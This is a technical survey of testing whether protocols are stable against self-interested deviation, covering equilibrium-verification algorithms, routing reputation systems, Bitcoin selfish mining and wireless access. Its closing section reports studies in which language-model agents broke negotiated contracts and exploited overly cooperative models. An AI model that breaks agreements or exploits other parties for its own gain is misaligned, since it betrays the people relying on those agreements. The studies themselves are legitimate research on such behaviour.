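The test is sound because of the margin in the third step. Except with probability alpha, a deviator's true payoff is at most η above the estimate, so the regret of an accepted protocol is at most ε. The researchers used ε = 0.06 and η = 0.01, so a protocol passed if the largest measured gain was at most 0.05. When the guarantee on η holds, a true gain of up to 0.04 always passes and one above 0.06 always fails. The proof treats the payoff from complying as known exactly, although the researchers estimated it from simulations.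 A careful user would also subtract the error in that estimate from the tolerance.

To guarantee this accuracy, the algorithm needs

K = (2|S|²|M|²|Q|²H⁴ / η²) × ln(2|S|²|A| / α)

samples for each combination of state and joint action. Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of joint actions and H the number of steps. |M| is the number of memory states in the protocol, and |Q| is the number needed to track progress towards an agent's goal. The total is |S||A|K, so it grows with the cube of the number of states. The published theorem has |Q|⁴ in the total, which is looser than the algorithm requires.

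These numbers are very large even for tiny games. With ten states, eight joint actions, five steps, |M| = |Q| = 1, η = 0.01 and alpha = 0.05, K is about 13 billion. Jothimurugan and colleagues used 1,000 samples in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover their results. Their estimates were still fairly accurate. A car that tried to move succeeded with probability 0.95, and estimating that probability from 1,000 samples gives a standard error of about 0.007.

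The experiments covered five traffic scenarios with three to five cars. Against the policies that VerifyNash had accepted, a learned best response gained at most 0.01 on average. When the cars instead learned independently, a best response gained between 0.20 and 0.51 in four scenarios, and the fifth ran out of time. The low gains for the accepted policies are encouraging, but they are only lower bounds on regret. The largest scenario used about 62 million simulated steps, with 1,000 samples for each state and each of 32 joint actions, so it can't have had more than about 1,900 states.

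### What VerifyNash certifies

VerifyNash certifies the protocol together with the punishments it adds, and those punishments may not be credible. They require the other agents to minimise the deviator's payoff even when this lowers their own, so the result is a Nash equilibrium that need not be subgame-perfect. The agents must also be able to see a deviation when it happens, which they can if the protocol prescribes a definite action and everyone observes what everyone else does. The method would not work in the shared service, where the operator misses some overuse, or in Aloha, where compliant nodes transmit at random and a single transmission therefore doesn't show whether a node has deviated.

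With three or more agents, punishment can also require the punishers to coordinate their random choices, because the algorithm treats them as a single player. Suppose two punishers each pick 0 or 1, and the deviator wins by guessing whether the picks are both 0, both 1 or mixed. With a shared source of random numbers, the punishers can make the three outcomes equally likely and limit the deviator's chance of winning to 1/3, but they can't get it below 4/9 if they pick independently. The 0.11 difference exceeds the tolerance of 0.06, so a protocol could pass the test and still be unstable among agents with no shared source.

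To test a protocol as written, an analyst can leave out the added punishments. The other agents then keep following the protocol after a deviation, including any punishments it already prescribes. The analyst solves the deviator's decision problem in the estimated model. The error bound still applies because Jothimurugan and colleagues proved it for any fixed behaviour of the other agents after a deviation.

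### Learning an equilibrium from complete runs

VerifyNash assumes the simulator can restart from any state it has already visited. He and Parker's PAC-CSG algorithm needs only complete runs from the initial state. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result is within a stated error except with a stated small probability, and "CSG" stands for "concurrent stochastic game". The algorithm handles two players and controls both while exploring. It must be given the rewards and the possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities.

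For each state and joint action, PAC-CSG keeps a confidence set, which contains every set of transition probabilities close enough to the observed frequencies. It steers play towards rarely sampled combinations of state and joint action by choosing the joint policy with the best chance of reaching one under the least favourable probabilities in the confidence sets. This matters most when some states are hard to reach. In a game that rewards players only after several steps of cooperation, He and Parker needed 43 million runs with this method and 730 million with random exploration.

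The algorithm stops exploring when the payoffs are accurate enough. Let w be the largest possible error in the transition probabilities for any state and joint action, adding up the errors over all next states. After h steps, the predicted distribution over states can be off by at most hw. If no reward exceeds R in size, adding up the effects over H steps gives a payoff error of at most

η = ½ R H² w.

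PAC-CSG stops when η is at most ε/4. With R = 1, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, w must be at most 0.000125, which is why the algorithm needs so many runs.

It then looks for a profile that is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium in every game consistent with the confidence sets. If the sets contain the true probabilities, any profile it finds is also an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the true game. If the true game has an exact equilibrium in stationary policies, the profile's combined payoff is within epsilon of that of the best such equilibrium.

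If the search finds nothing, the true game has no exact equilibrium in stationary policies. To prove this, He and Parker use the Nash margin, the smallest amount by which complying beats deviating across all players, states and deviations. They count "no change" as a deviation, so the margin is never above zero. It is zero for an exact equilibrium, and otherwise it is minus the largest regret from any state. Moving from the true game to another game in the confidence sets changes each payoff by at most 2η, and so changes any deviation gain by at most 4η. Since 4η is at most epsilon when the algorithm stops, an exact equilibrium of the true game would be an epsilon-Nash equilibrium in every game in the confidence sets, and the search would have found it.

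This certificate is sound but incomplete, because a game can lack an exact equilibrium and still have an approximate one that passes. He and Parker tested both cases. In all ten runs on a game called Cyclic Preferences, the algorithm correctly reported that no exact stationary equilibrium exists. In Hide-or-Run, a player does better the closer its probability of hiding is to 1 but does worse at exactly 1, so there is no best stationary policy. The algorithm returned a policy that hides with probability 0.999.

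### How many runs would a realistic game need?

He and Parker proved that the number of runs grows no faster than

R²H⁴|S|²|A| / (p ε²),

apart from constants and logarithms. Here p is the minimum reachability. It means that for even the hardest combination of state and joint action, some joint policy reaches it with probability at least p in a run, whatever the transition probabilities.

Consider the game from the start of this section, with 1,000 states, 16 joint actions and 20 steps. With ε = 0.1, p = 0.01 and R = 1, the formula gives

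(160,000 × 1,000,000 × 16) / (0.01 × 0.01) = 2.56 × 10¹⁶.

The constants and logarithms in the proof raise this to about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ at an error probability of 0.05. In tests on one family of games, the number of runs grew more slowly than the bound in some respects, as the 1.44th power of the number of states and the 3.94th power of the number of steps. The table includes an extrapolation from those tests, which assumes that states in the larger game are no harder to reach. The times assume a simulator that completes a million runs per second.

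| Game and method of calculation | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test game: 4 states, 4 joint actions, 3 steps, ε = 0.2 (measured) | 5.9 million | 6 seconds |
| Larger game, extrapolated from measured growth | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 14 years |
| Larger game, formula without constants or logarithms | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 810 years |
| Larger game, full bound from the proof | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 720,000 years |

The games that He and Parker solved are much smaller. Their six main benchmarks took between 13 million and 244 million runs. Their scaling tests went up to 60 states, 64 joint actions or 15 steps, changing only one of these at a time. The slowest configuration took about five hours per random seed. When the probabilities are known, a computer can test a protocol in the 1,000-state game in under a second. Almost all of the computation therefore goes into learning the probabilities, so an analyst who can read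 them from the simulator's code should do so.

PAC-CSG also needs more simulation because it finds an equilibrium instead of testing one. It has to estimate what happens under every joint action, since any of them might be part of the equilibrium. If the analyst already has a protocol that prescribes a definite action in each state, only joint actions in which at most one agent deviates matter. With ten agents and four actions each, that leaves 31 joint actions per state instead of about a million.

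### Infinitely many deviations

The methods above need a finite number of actions, but a bidder in an auction can usually bid any amount. Testing a finite grid of bids can still limit how much any bid could gain, provided that changing a bid by some amount changes the expected gain by at most L times that amount. Every bid is within half a grid step of a tested one, so the gain from an untested bid is at most the largest gain among the tested bids plus L times half a step. A grid that has a tested bid within a fixed distance of every possible bid is called a cover.

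In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders each have a private value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the protocol is to bid half that value. The analyst tests values and bids in steps of 0.01, leaving out bids above the bidder's value because they can't earn a profit. The gain changes by at most 2 per unit of bid and 1 per unit of value, so the largest gain between grid points can exceed the largest gain on the grid by at most 2 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.005 = 0.015.

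Sampling error adds to this. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect the rival's, so the same simulated rival bids can be used to estimate the payoff from every bid on the grid. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, about 61,000 simulated rival bids are enough to estimate all 5,201 payoffs to within 0.01 with probability at least 95%. Simulating separately for each payoff would take about 318 million. A gain is the difference between two payoffs, so a measured gain can be off by 0.02. If the largest measured gain is 0.01, no bidder can gain more than 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.045 by changing its bid.

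The assumption that payoffs change gradually needs justification, because a bidder's payoff against any particular rival bid jumps at the point where the bidder starts to win. Averaging over the rival's bids smooths out these jumps only if those bids are spread out, and a jump remains if the rival often bids exactly the same amount. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik addressed this problem for several kinds of auction, including first-price auctions, in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019). They estimated how much a bidder could gain by misreporting its value, using a finite set of true and reported values, and proved that the largest gain in that set is close to the largest gain overall.

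Auctions with several stages are harder because an early bid can change what happens later, so the analyst can't always reuse the same runs for every deviation. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler developed a verifier for such auctions that divides the possible observations and bids at each stage into a grid. They proved that its error shrinks as the grid becomes finer and the number of samples grows, provided the bidders' strategies change gradually with what they observe. But the number of cases multiplies with each stage. With ten possible observations and ten possible bids per stage, four stages produce 100 million combinations.

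## Did following the protocol pay in the systems tested so far?

Researchers have tested incentives in systems far larger than the games for which they can prove stability. One study examined a routing protocol with thousands of machines, and many have examined Bitcoin. Following the protocol usually benefited machines that were themselves under attack and miners too small to profit from breaking the rules, but it often did not benefit others.

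### A routing protocol with thousands of machines

In introduction-based routing, a machine can open a new connection only if a machine already connected to both sides introduces them. Machines also report misbehaviour and use reputation scores to decide which connections to refuse or drop. The protocol makes attacks easier to trace and stop, but a machine that complies gives up some useful connections.

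Wellman and colleagues simulated three such networks. Clients send messages to servers, while internet service providers (ISPs) and a few "root" machines make the introductions. Other machines attack a chosen target with 5 per cent of the messages they send it. The target detects 90 per cent of these attacks, and 30 per cent of the undetected ones succeed. Another group files false reports to damage a target's reputation.

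The candidate strategies for each role initially included the one the protocol's designers recommend and one that ignores reputations altogether. The researchers then repeated four steps:

1. Simulate combinations of the candidate strategies and look for equilibria in which all players in a role use the same strategy or the same random mix.
2. Compare each equilibrium with every other candidate strategy. Confirm it if no switch gains more than a small tolerance.
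3. Take the most compliant equilibrium and search outside the candidate list for a non-compliant strategy that does better against it. In alternate rounds, take the least compliant equilibrium and search for a compliant strategy.
4. Add any successful strategy to the list and return to step 1.

The search in step 3 changes a strategy's settings a little at a time. In the first two networks, each variation got 15 runs and the best five got 40. The best two became the starting points for the next round, and the search stopped when payoffs no longer improved. Searching for both compliant and non-compliant strategies makes the comparison fairer, because searching only for violations would give non-compliance more chances to win.

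The study took a year and about 3.4 million runs. A run of the largest network lasted about ten minutes, so its 778,000 runs used roughly 15 years of processor time.

### Who complied?

The table counts equilibria with a regret of at most 10. Payoffs were generally above 100,000 for ISPs and roots and above a million for clients and servers.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
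| Machines, excluding attackers | 4,956 | 633 | 2,045 |
| Targets of attack | Servers | Clients and servers | Clients and servers |
| Simulation runs | 778,000 | 2,566,000 | 54,000 |
| Equilibria | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| Servers | Comply | Comply | Do not comply |
| Clients | Varies | Comply | Comply |
| ISPs | Varies | Varies | Do not comply |
| Roots | Varies | Varies | Do not comply |
| Share of machines that comply | 1.0–99.3% | 96.8–99.8% | 96.8% |

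In the first network, servers used the same compliant strategy in all 11 equilibria. The search had found this strategy, and it did significantly better than the designers' own. Clients were not under attack, and their behaviour ranged from full compliance to none. The study does not show whether most of that network would comply, because clients make up 98 per cent of the machines and both outcomes are close to equilibrium.

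Clients complied in both networks where they were targets. The second network was also smaller and used a different set of strategies, so comparing it with the first does not isolate the effect of being attacked. It is still plausible that clients complied because they were targets, since reputation scores help a machine avoid attackers.

The exception is the third network, where servers were under attack and did not comply. Their strategy does use reputations, but it adjusts them by less than the researchers' cutoff for compliance, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. A server would lose only 22 by switching to a compliant strategy, which is less than the tolerance of 70 for that network. A client that stopped complying would lose at least 1,275. The result also depends on a client strategy that the search added in its last round. Without that strategy, the only equilibrium has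 every role except the ISPs complying, so another round could have changed the result again.

Full compliance was never an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues suggest that once enough machines comply, the network is safe enough for the rest to avoid the burden of complying. They conclude that partial compliance meets the protocol's security goals, and that intermediaries need stronger incentives.

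The ranking of equilibria by regret is less reliable than the pattern across roles. The researchers report no standard errors. With 80 runs per profile, measuring a gain of 10 with a standard error of 5 would require the standard deviation of payoffs between runs to be only about 32, which is about 0.003 per cent of a client's payoff.

### What six players can show about 4,956 machines

A game with 4,956 players is too large to solve, so the researchers had each player control a group of machines. In the first network, three players controlled 1,617 clients each. One player controlled all 49 servers, another all 49 ISPs and another all seven roots. When a player changes strategy, every machine it controls changes too, and the player's payoff is the average payoff of those machines.

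The reduced game therefore measures what servers earn on average if all 49 switch together, rather than what one server gains by deviating alone. It identifies the best common setting for servers, but in the Aloha tests that setting was not the stable one. If one server's reports also protect the other 48, a lone server could stop reporting and keep most of the protection, and the reduced game would not reveal this gain. Merging devices had a similar effect in the IEEE 802.15.4 tests, where waiting became stable once each user controlled several devices.

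The second network is a somewhat better test because two players controlled nine servers each. The servers still complied. A more direct check would be to take a finished equilibrium, change one machine's settings in the full network and measure that machine's payoff.

The researchers simulated 36 per cent of the possible profiles in the first network, 2 per cent in the second and 23 per cent in the third. They could still confirm equilibria, because confirming one requires simulating only the profiles in which all players use its strategies and those in which one player deviates. For the equilibrium in the third network, that meant 26 of about 11,000 profiles. But the profiles they did not simulate may contain other equilibria, including some in which servers do not comply. The possible profiles also include only combinations of the 25 to 37 candidate strategies, which are a tiny part of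 the full range of settings.

### Selfish mining in Bitcoin

Bitcoin records transactions in a chain of blocks. Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds a block and earns a reward if that block stays in the chain. Under the protocol, miners publish each block immediately and build on the longest chain they know. If two chains are equally long, miners build on the one they heard of first. When everyone complies, a miner with a fraction s of the computing power earns a fraction s of the rewards.

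Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a miner can earn more than this by delaying publication. The selfish miner keeps a new block secret and builds on it while the others keep working on the public chain. What happens next depends on its lead:

- If the others find a block when the selfish miner is one ahead, it publishes its block at once, and the two chains compete as equals.
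- If the selfish miner gets two or more ahead, it keeps mining in secret. When the others reduce its lead to one, it publishes everything, and their blocks drop out of the chain.

Miners who break the protocol and honest miners both waste work, but the honest miners can waste a larger share of theirs. Bitcoin adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep the chain growing at a steady rate, so miners with a larger share of the surviving blocks eventually earn more.

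The result depends on γ (gamma), the fraction of honest computing power that builds on the selfish miner's block during a tie. By tracking how often each lead occurs, Eyal and Sirer calculated the selfish miner's share of the rewards:

[s(1 − s)²(4s + γ(1 − 2s)) − s³] / [1 − s(1 + (2 − s)s)].

Subtracting s gives the deviation gain, which the table shows in percentage points of all rewards.

| Miner's computing power | γ = 0 | γ = ½ | γ = 1 |
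|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7.0 | −1.8 | +3.5 |
| 30% | −2.7 | +2.7 | +8.1 |
| 40% | +8.4 | +12.6 | +16.7 |

Selfish mining earns more than following the protocol when s is above (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ). This threshold is one third at γ = 0, one quarter at γ = ½ and zero at γ = 1. Eyal and Sirer checked the formula by simulating 1,000 miners. They also argued that a selfish miner could push γ close to 1 by filling the network with machines that pass on its blocks first. To prevent this, they proposed that miners choose at random between equally long chains, which would fix γ at ½ and raise the threshold from near zero to one quarter.

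### From one attack to the best attack

The threshold of one quarter applies to one deviation, and a better one might be profitable for smaller miners. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, searched for the best response. Since all the other miners comply, the selfish miner faces a single-player problem. The state consists of the lengths of the two competing chains and whether the selfish miner can force a tie. At each step, the miner can give up its chain, publish enough blocks to win, publish enough to tie, or wait.

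The miner wants to maximise its share of all rewards, which is a ratio, while standard solvers maximise sums or averages. The researchers therefore guessed a share ρ (rho), gave the miner 1 − ρ for each of its own accepted blocks, and subtracted ρ for each accepted block of the others. If the best policy earns more than zero on average, the miner can get a share above ρ, so the next guess should be higher. Repeating this converges on the best possible share.

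The chains can grow without limit, so the researchers also had to cap their length in the model. One version of the model underpays the miner at the cap and another overpays, which gives lower and upper bounds on the true value. The upper bound holds for every policy in the model, so the researchers can use it to prove that honest mining is optimal for a miner of a given size.

Under the best policy, a miner sometimes keeps mining on its own chain after falling behind, whereas in Eyal and Sirer's original attack it abandons it immediately. The improvement is usually small. A miner with one third of the computing power and γ = 0 breaks even with the original attack and earns a share of 0.337 with the best policy.

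The search found a more serious problem with the proposed repair, which breaks ties at random. The repair protects against a miner with excellent connections, but it also allows a deviation that the original rule did not. A miner that has fallen behind can catch up and still attract half of the honest miners, even though its block arrived later. This lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.2321.

Sapirshtein and colleagues tested their policies in simulations of ten million blocks and report that the shares matched to within 0.000001. Random variation alone should produce errors of about 0.0001 in runs of that length, so the reported figure is probably a misprint unless they used an unreported method to reduce the noise.

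Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo (2026), in *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining*, prove tighter bounds on the threshold for a richer model. In their model, a miner can split its power between honest and strategic mining, and γ has two values, depending on which side caught up to create the tie. They calculated the bounds with exact fractions for a million combinations of these values. The threshold never rises when either value rises, so the results also locate it to within 0.001 between the tested points. Earlier provable bounds, for a simpler model, were 0.308 and 0.455.

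### When several miners deviate

*SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to search for deviations from the protocol. With γ = ½ and one strategic miner, the program learned to mine honestly when the miner's share was below 25 per cent, and came within 1 per cent of the best possible result when the share was higher.

Learning is also useful when the model behind an "optimal" policy is wrong. Sapirshtein and colleagues assumed that a miner's share of mining power stays constant, but real shares fluctuate as other miners come and go. In simulations based on Bitcoin's hourly data, the learned policy earned 0.585 of the rewards and the "optimal" one earned 0.566. Hou and colleagues consider this difference to be within statistical error, but they report standard deviations of about 0.019 across 100 runs, which implies standard errors of about 0.002. If the runs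 were independent, the difference is about seven times its own standard error.

The researchers then gave the learner an opponent that used the best single-miner attack. The learner earned more than it would have by copying that attack, so two miners who both use it are not in equilibrium. When three learning miners competed, they settled on honest mining, even though training included a temporary bonus for withholding blocks. The researchers say this suggests, but does not prove, that honest mining is an equilibrium among three or more strategic miners. In the run they describe in most detail, each miner had 17.3 per cent of the computing power, too little for a lone selfish miner to profit from the original attack at the same γ of one third.

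*Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (2026) estimates thresholds from five simulations of 100,000 rounds for each setting. It counts an attack as profitable once the miner's share of the rewards reaches its share of the computing power. That comparison is right if everyone else complies, but not if another miner is already attacking. If a miner with 40 per cent of the power mines selfishly at γ = ½, it takes 52.6 per cent of the rewards, and a compliant miner with 20 per cent of the power earns only 15.8 per cent. The compliant miner would gain by attacking too if that raised its share of the rewards to 17 per cent, even though this is still below 20 per cent.

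### Repairing a protocol with reviews and punishments

Changing one rule did not make Bitcoin safe from medium-sized miners. Another approach is to keep the rules and punish agents that appear to break them. *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks* (Phan, Park and van der Schaar, 2010) develops this approach for nodes that share a channel divided into time slots, where a message gets through only if exactly one node transmits in a slot.

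With five nodes, the best common rule is for each to transmit with probability 0.2. Each node then succeeds in 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 8.2 per cent of slots. A node that transmits in every slot while the others comply succeeds in 41 per cent, so the rule is not an equilibrium.

Nodes cannot observe one another's transmission probabilities, but each can count how many of its own messages got through. In the repaired protocol, all nodes comply for a review phase of L slots. Each node then compares its success rate with the 8.2 per cent it should expect, minus a margin B. If its rate is above this level, it complies for another M slots; otherwise, it transmits in all M slots as a punishment. Then a new review begins.

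The test can fail in two ways. False punishment, with probability F, means at least one node starts punishing although everyone complied. Missed detection, with probability D, means nobody punishes a node that deviated. A wider margin lowers F but raises D. Longer reviews eventually reduce both towards zero if the margin is small enough.

Suppose a deviator always transmits with probability p instead of the prescribed probability c. For N nodes, the protocol deters it if

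(p − c) × L ≤ [(1 − F)^((N−1)/N) − (1 − c)(1 − F) − pD] × M.

The left side is the deviator's gain during the review. The bracket is its average loss in each later slot, compared with a node that complies. Both sides leave out the same factor, the probability that no other node transmits when all the others comply. If the bracket is positive, a long enough M will deter the deviation; otherwise, the errors are too common for any length of punishment to work.

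For five nodes, p = 0.7, B = 0.04 and a protocol small enough for 8-bit memory, Phan and colleagues chose L = 23 and M = 94. With these values, a node punishes only if none of its messages got through during the review. Their formulas give a missed detection probability of 7 per cent and a false punishment probability of 53 per cent. Yet the network loses only 12 per cent of its throughput, because a single punishing node uses the channel itself and total throughput stays the same. The loss comes from the 15 per cent of reviews after which two or more compliant nodes punish at once and block everything.

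The researchers chose these settings to deter a node that transmits with probability 0.7. Applying their model to other deviations gives the following payoffs, in successful messages per slot.

| Behaviour of one node | Payoff | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.072 | – |
| Always transmit with probability 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.000 |
| Always transmit with probability 0.4 | 0.078 | +0.006 |
| Transmit in every slot | 0.081 | +0.008 |
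| Comply during reviews, then transmit in every slot | 0.196 | +0.124 |

A node that transmits with probability 0.4 is harder to detect. A node that transmits in every slot always triggers punishment, but it gains so much during the review that the punishment would have to last 108 slots instead of 94. Phan and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings and long enough reviews, no node can gain more than a chosen epsilon, however small, by transmitting with a constant probability.

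Longer reviews do not stop the last deviation in the table, which nearly triples the node's payoff. The node behaves perfectly whenever the others are checking, then acts as if it were punishing someone. The others cannot tell this from real punishment because each node sees only its own test result. Phan and colleagues recognised this weakness and limited their guarantee for private signals to simpler deviations.

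Their solution uses information that every node can see, namely whether each slot was empty, successful or blocked by a collision. All nodes therefore reach the same verdict and can begin a new review immediately after a pass, without an unmonitored phase. If the test fails, they all transmit in every slot for M slots. This punishment is credible because a node cannot get a message through while the others transmit constantly, so it gains nothing by holding back. For any chosen epsilon, the designer can choose settings so that no deviation gains more than epsilon and the loss of throughput is as small as desired.

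### Deviations outside the model

The profitable deviations these tests found mostly involved better settings or timing, such as a different reputation threshold or a better moment to publish a block. The tests missed deviations that depended on something the model left out, and more simulation runs would not have found them.

The mining thresholds above, for example, assume that blocks reach everyone instantly. Sapirshtein and colleagues proved that with any network delay, every miner has a profitable deviation, however small its share, so honest mining is not an exact Nash equilibrium. The deviation is to comply until the miner is one block behind in a very long race, and then try to catch up instead of giving up. But small miners almost never reach such a race, so the gain may be tiny, and honest mining may still be an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for a very small epsilon.

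A protocol can also be stable on its own but fail when combined with another. Casper FFG was a voting scheme that Ethereum, another blockchain, planned to add to its mining protocol. Voters put down deposits and choose between competing blocks called checkpoints. Earlier work had shown that honest voting was a Nash equilibrium. Hou and colleagues let one agent both mine and vote in a simplified version, and their program found an attack that raised the agent's share of the voting rewards by up to 30 per cent. The agent secretly mines two checkpoints. When the honest miners publish a checkpoint, the agent publishes its first one to split the vote. It waits until almost a third of the votes have gone to the honest checkpoint and then publishes its second, making its chain the longest. The remaining voters have to support the attacker's chain, and those who voted for the honest checkpoint lose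 money.

Other sources of income can lower the threshold too. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports thresholds estimated from learned policies that take transaction fees into account. The threshold is 0.20 after three halvings of Bitcoin's fixed block reward, 0.17 after four and 0.12 after five, because occasional large fees matter more to miners as the reward shrinks. In another study in the survey, selfish miners could bribe small miners willing to depart from the protocol. The threshold was 0.21 when half of the miners were of this kind and 0.19 when three quarters were. A better attack could lower these figures further.

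In 2025 a blockchain project called Qubic tried selfish mining on Monero, a live cryptocurrency network. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks and estimated that it had 23.4 per cent of the network's computing power on average, and 28.3 per cent during ten periods of apparent selfish mining. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to zero. In theory, the original attack is then profitable only with more than one third of the computing power, so Qubic should have lost money. Over those periods and the gaps between them, it earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0 per cent fewer than the 11,505 that Lee and Kim estimate it would have earned by mining honestly. The loss would have been about twice as large if mining difficulty had not fallen after its attacks.

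Qubic did not follow one fixed strategy. It varied the timing of its block releases and sometimes mined two blocks on the same parent, which wasted its own work. It also had possible motives beyond mining rewards, since it publicly described the campaign as a takeover of Monero and used the proceeds to support its own token. That token ended the period 43 per cent lower, although Lee and Kim note that one cannot tell from prices alone whether the publicity was worth it. The campaign lost Qubic mining rewards, so an analyst who counted only those rewards would have wrongly concluded that Qubic would comply.

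## What changes when the agents are language models?

In most of the tests so far, it was clear who chose each policy. For example, a wireless node set its own waiting time, and a miner decided when to publish a block. It is less clear with language-model agents, because a provider trains the model, an operator adds instructions and tools, and a user gives the agent a task. All three can change what the agent does, and they may want different things, so the analyst has to choose one of them as the player before measuring any payoffs.

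### Who is the player?

Suppose agents from several companies send jobs to a shared service, which handles jobs marked "urgent" first. Under the protocol, an agent may mark a job urgent only if it is due within an hour. The obvious deviation is to mark every job urgent, but the test depends on who does this.

| Player | What it can change | Payoff | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Its own requests to one agent | Value of its finished jobs, minus fees | All other requests, prompts and models |
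| Operator | Prompts, tools and choice of model for all its agents | Its profit, or the total for its users | Other operators' agents |
| Provider | The model behind many operators' agents | Its revenue, or the total for everyone its model serves | Agents that use other providers' models |

Holding the other agents fixed requires keeping constant everything that affects their behaviour, including the exact model version, system prompt, tools, randomness setting and any stored memories.

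In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) treat the operator as the player and its choice of model as its strategy. They ran ten openly available models against one another in five two-player games, with 300 runs per pairing. The models behaved like different strategies. In the game of Chicken, where each player dares or swerves and both do worst if both dare, the 8-billion-parameter version of the Granite model dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared.

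The best model also depended on whether the payoff included the cost of running it. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, Llama 3.3 70B scored 48.9 out of 100 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.4. When the researchers weighted the game score and running cost equally, the smaller model scored 69.8 and the larger one 65.7. An operator that pays for the computation could therefore gain by switching to a model that makes its users worse off. These scores are averages over many opponents, so they are not deviation gains.

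The list of deviations should include everything the player could realistically do. An operator can do much more than reword a prompt, such as train the model for the task. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that was trained to bargain and earned more than twice as much as leading general-purpose models. An analyst who tried only new prompts could miss a gain of that size.

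Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, show how to search for such deviations. Agents they trained by reinforcement learning to maximise their own reward could exploit the overly cooperative GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. They then trained other agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the opponent's interests into account and teaches agents to reward cooperation and punish greed. When they held one of these agents fixed and trained a selfish opponent against it, the opponent did not learn to exploit it, although a stronger search might find a way to do so.

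Compliance needs a definition too, because operators usually write the rules for these agents in ordinary language. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) translate each contract into a formal condition on the whole run. A pair of policies complies if it meets the condition with at least a chosen probability. This allows for accidents, such as a delivery that spoils on the way. In the queue, an agent that misjudges one deadline in 200 could still count as compliant.

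### Would it pay, and will the agent do it?

A deviation gain measures how much more an agent could earn by breaking a protocol, but a language model may not take the opportunity. Sajja and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks. The agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. When the researchers told agents not to do this, or described institutional incentives against it, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, and the agents earned significantly less. A plain instruction doesn't change how much a breach would earn, so behaviour can change a lot while the deviation gain stays the same.

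*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) reports an even larger effect of prompts on four small models. When given personas, the agents favoured the "Green Transition" outcome in over 99 per cent of cases, whether or not they could see the payoffs. A single design choice changed the rate at which agents reached an equilibrium by up to 90 percentage points. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate instead of settling on a Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum.

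Theory also gives some reason to expect agents' behaviour to match their incentives. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which agents that infer one another's strategies and plan ahead eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. But the result applies to infinitely repeated games, so it offers little reassurance about a negotiation that lasts 20 messages.

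An analyst should report both the deviation gain and how often agents deviate under the prompts in use, because the two call for different remedies. If agents would gain by deviating but comply anyway, their operator still has a reason to rewrite their prompts so that they deviate, and the protocol needs a penalty or better detection. If agents deviate even though they don't gain by it, a larger penalty may have no effect, and changing the prompt or the model is more likely to help.

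### Truthful bids over A2A and MCP

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) shows how easily the two questions get mixed up. It looks at two widely used standards. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks and negotiate, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Both specify how messages travel, but neither prevents an agent from gaining by misrepresenting what it wants. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote the rules of bargaining and auctions as message formats for A2A and tested them on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, with 30 trials per condition. Every agent in a trial used the same model.

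In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each valued its favourite good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, and their favourites differed. Giving each agent all of its favourite good produces the maximum total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. With a fixed message format, every negotiation ended in agreement, and agents using the smaller model achieved 76 per cent of the maximum, compared with 84 per cent for those using the larger model.

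The researchers then added a program that checked each message against the rules before passing it on. They report that this made outcomes more consistent for both models. The evidence is good for the smaller model, where the standard deviation of outcomes fell from 0.152 to 0.083. For the larger model, it fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, which could easily be chance with 30 trials.

In the auction, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. This rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can do better than by bidding its true value, whatever the others do. The agent that valued the item at 90 won every auction. With Llama 4 Scout, it bid 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a strategy-proof rule does not guarantee truthful behaviour, and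 that the result depends on the model.

That correctly describes the agents' behaviour, but the untruthful bids provide almost no evidence about incentives. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so its own bid doesn't affect its payoff as long as it wins. If the other agents bid close to their values, the winner earned about 25 with any bid between 75 and 100, and all 30 bids were best responses. Albayaydh and Zhao had planned to count a false bid as a violation only if it changed the outcome in the bidder's favour. By that definition, neither model's winning bids included a violation.

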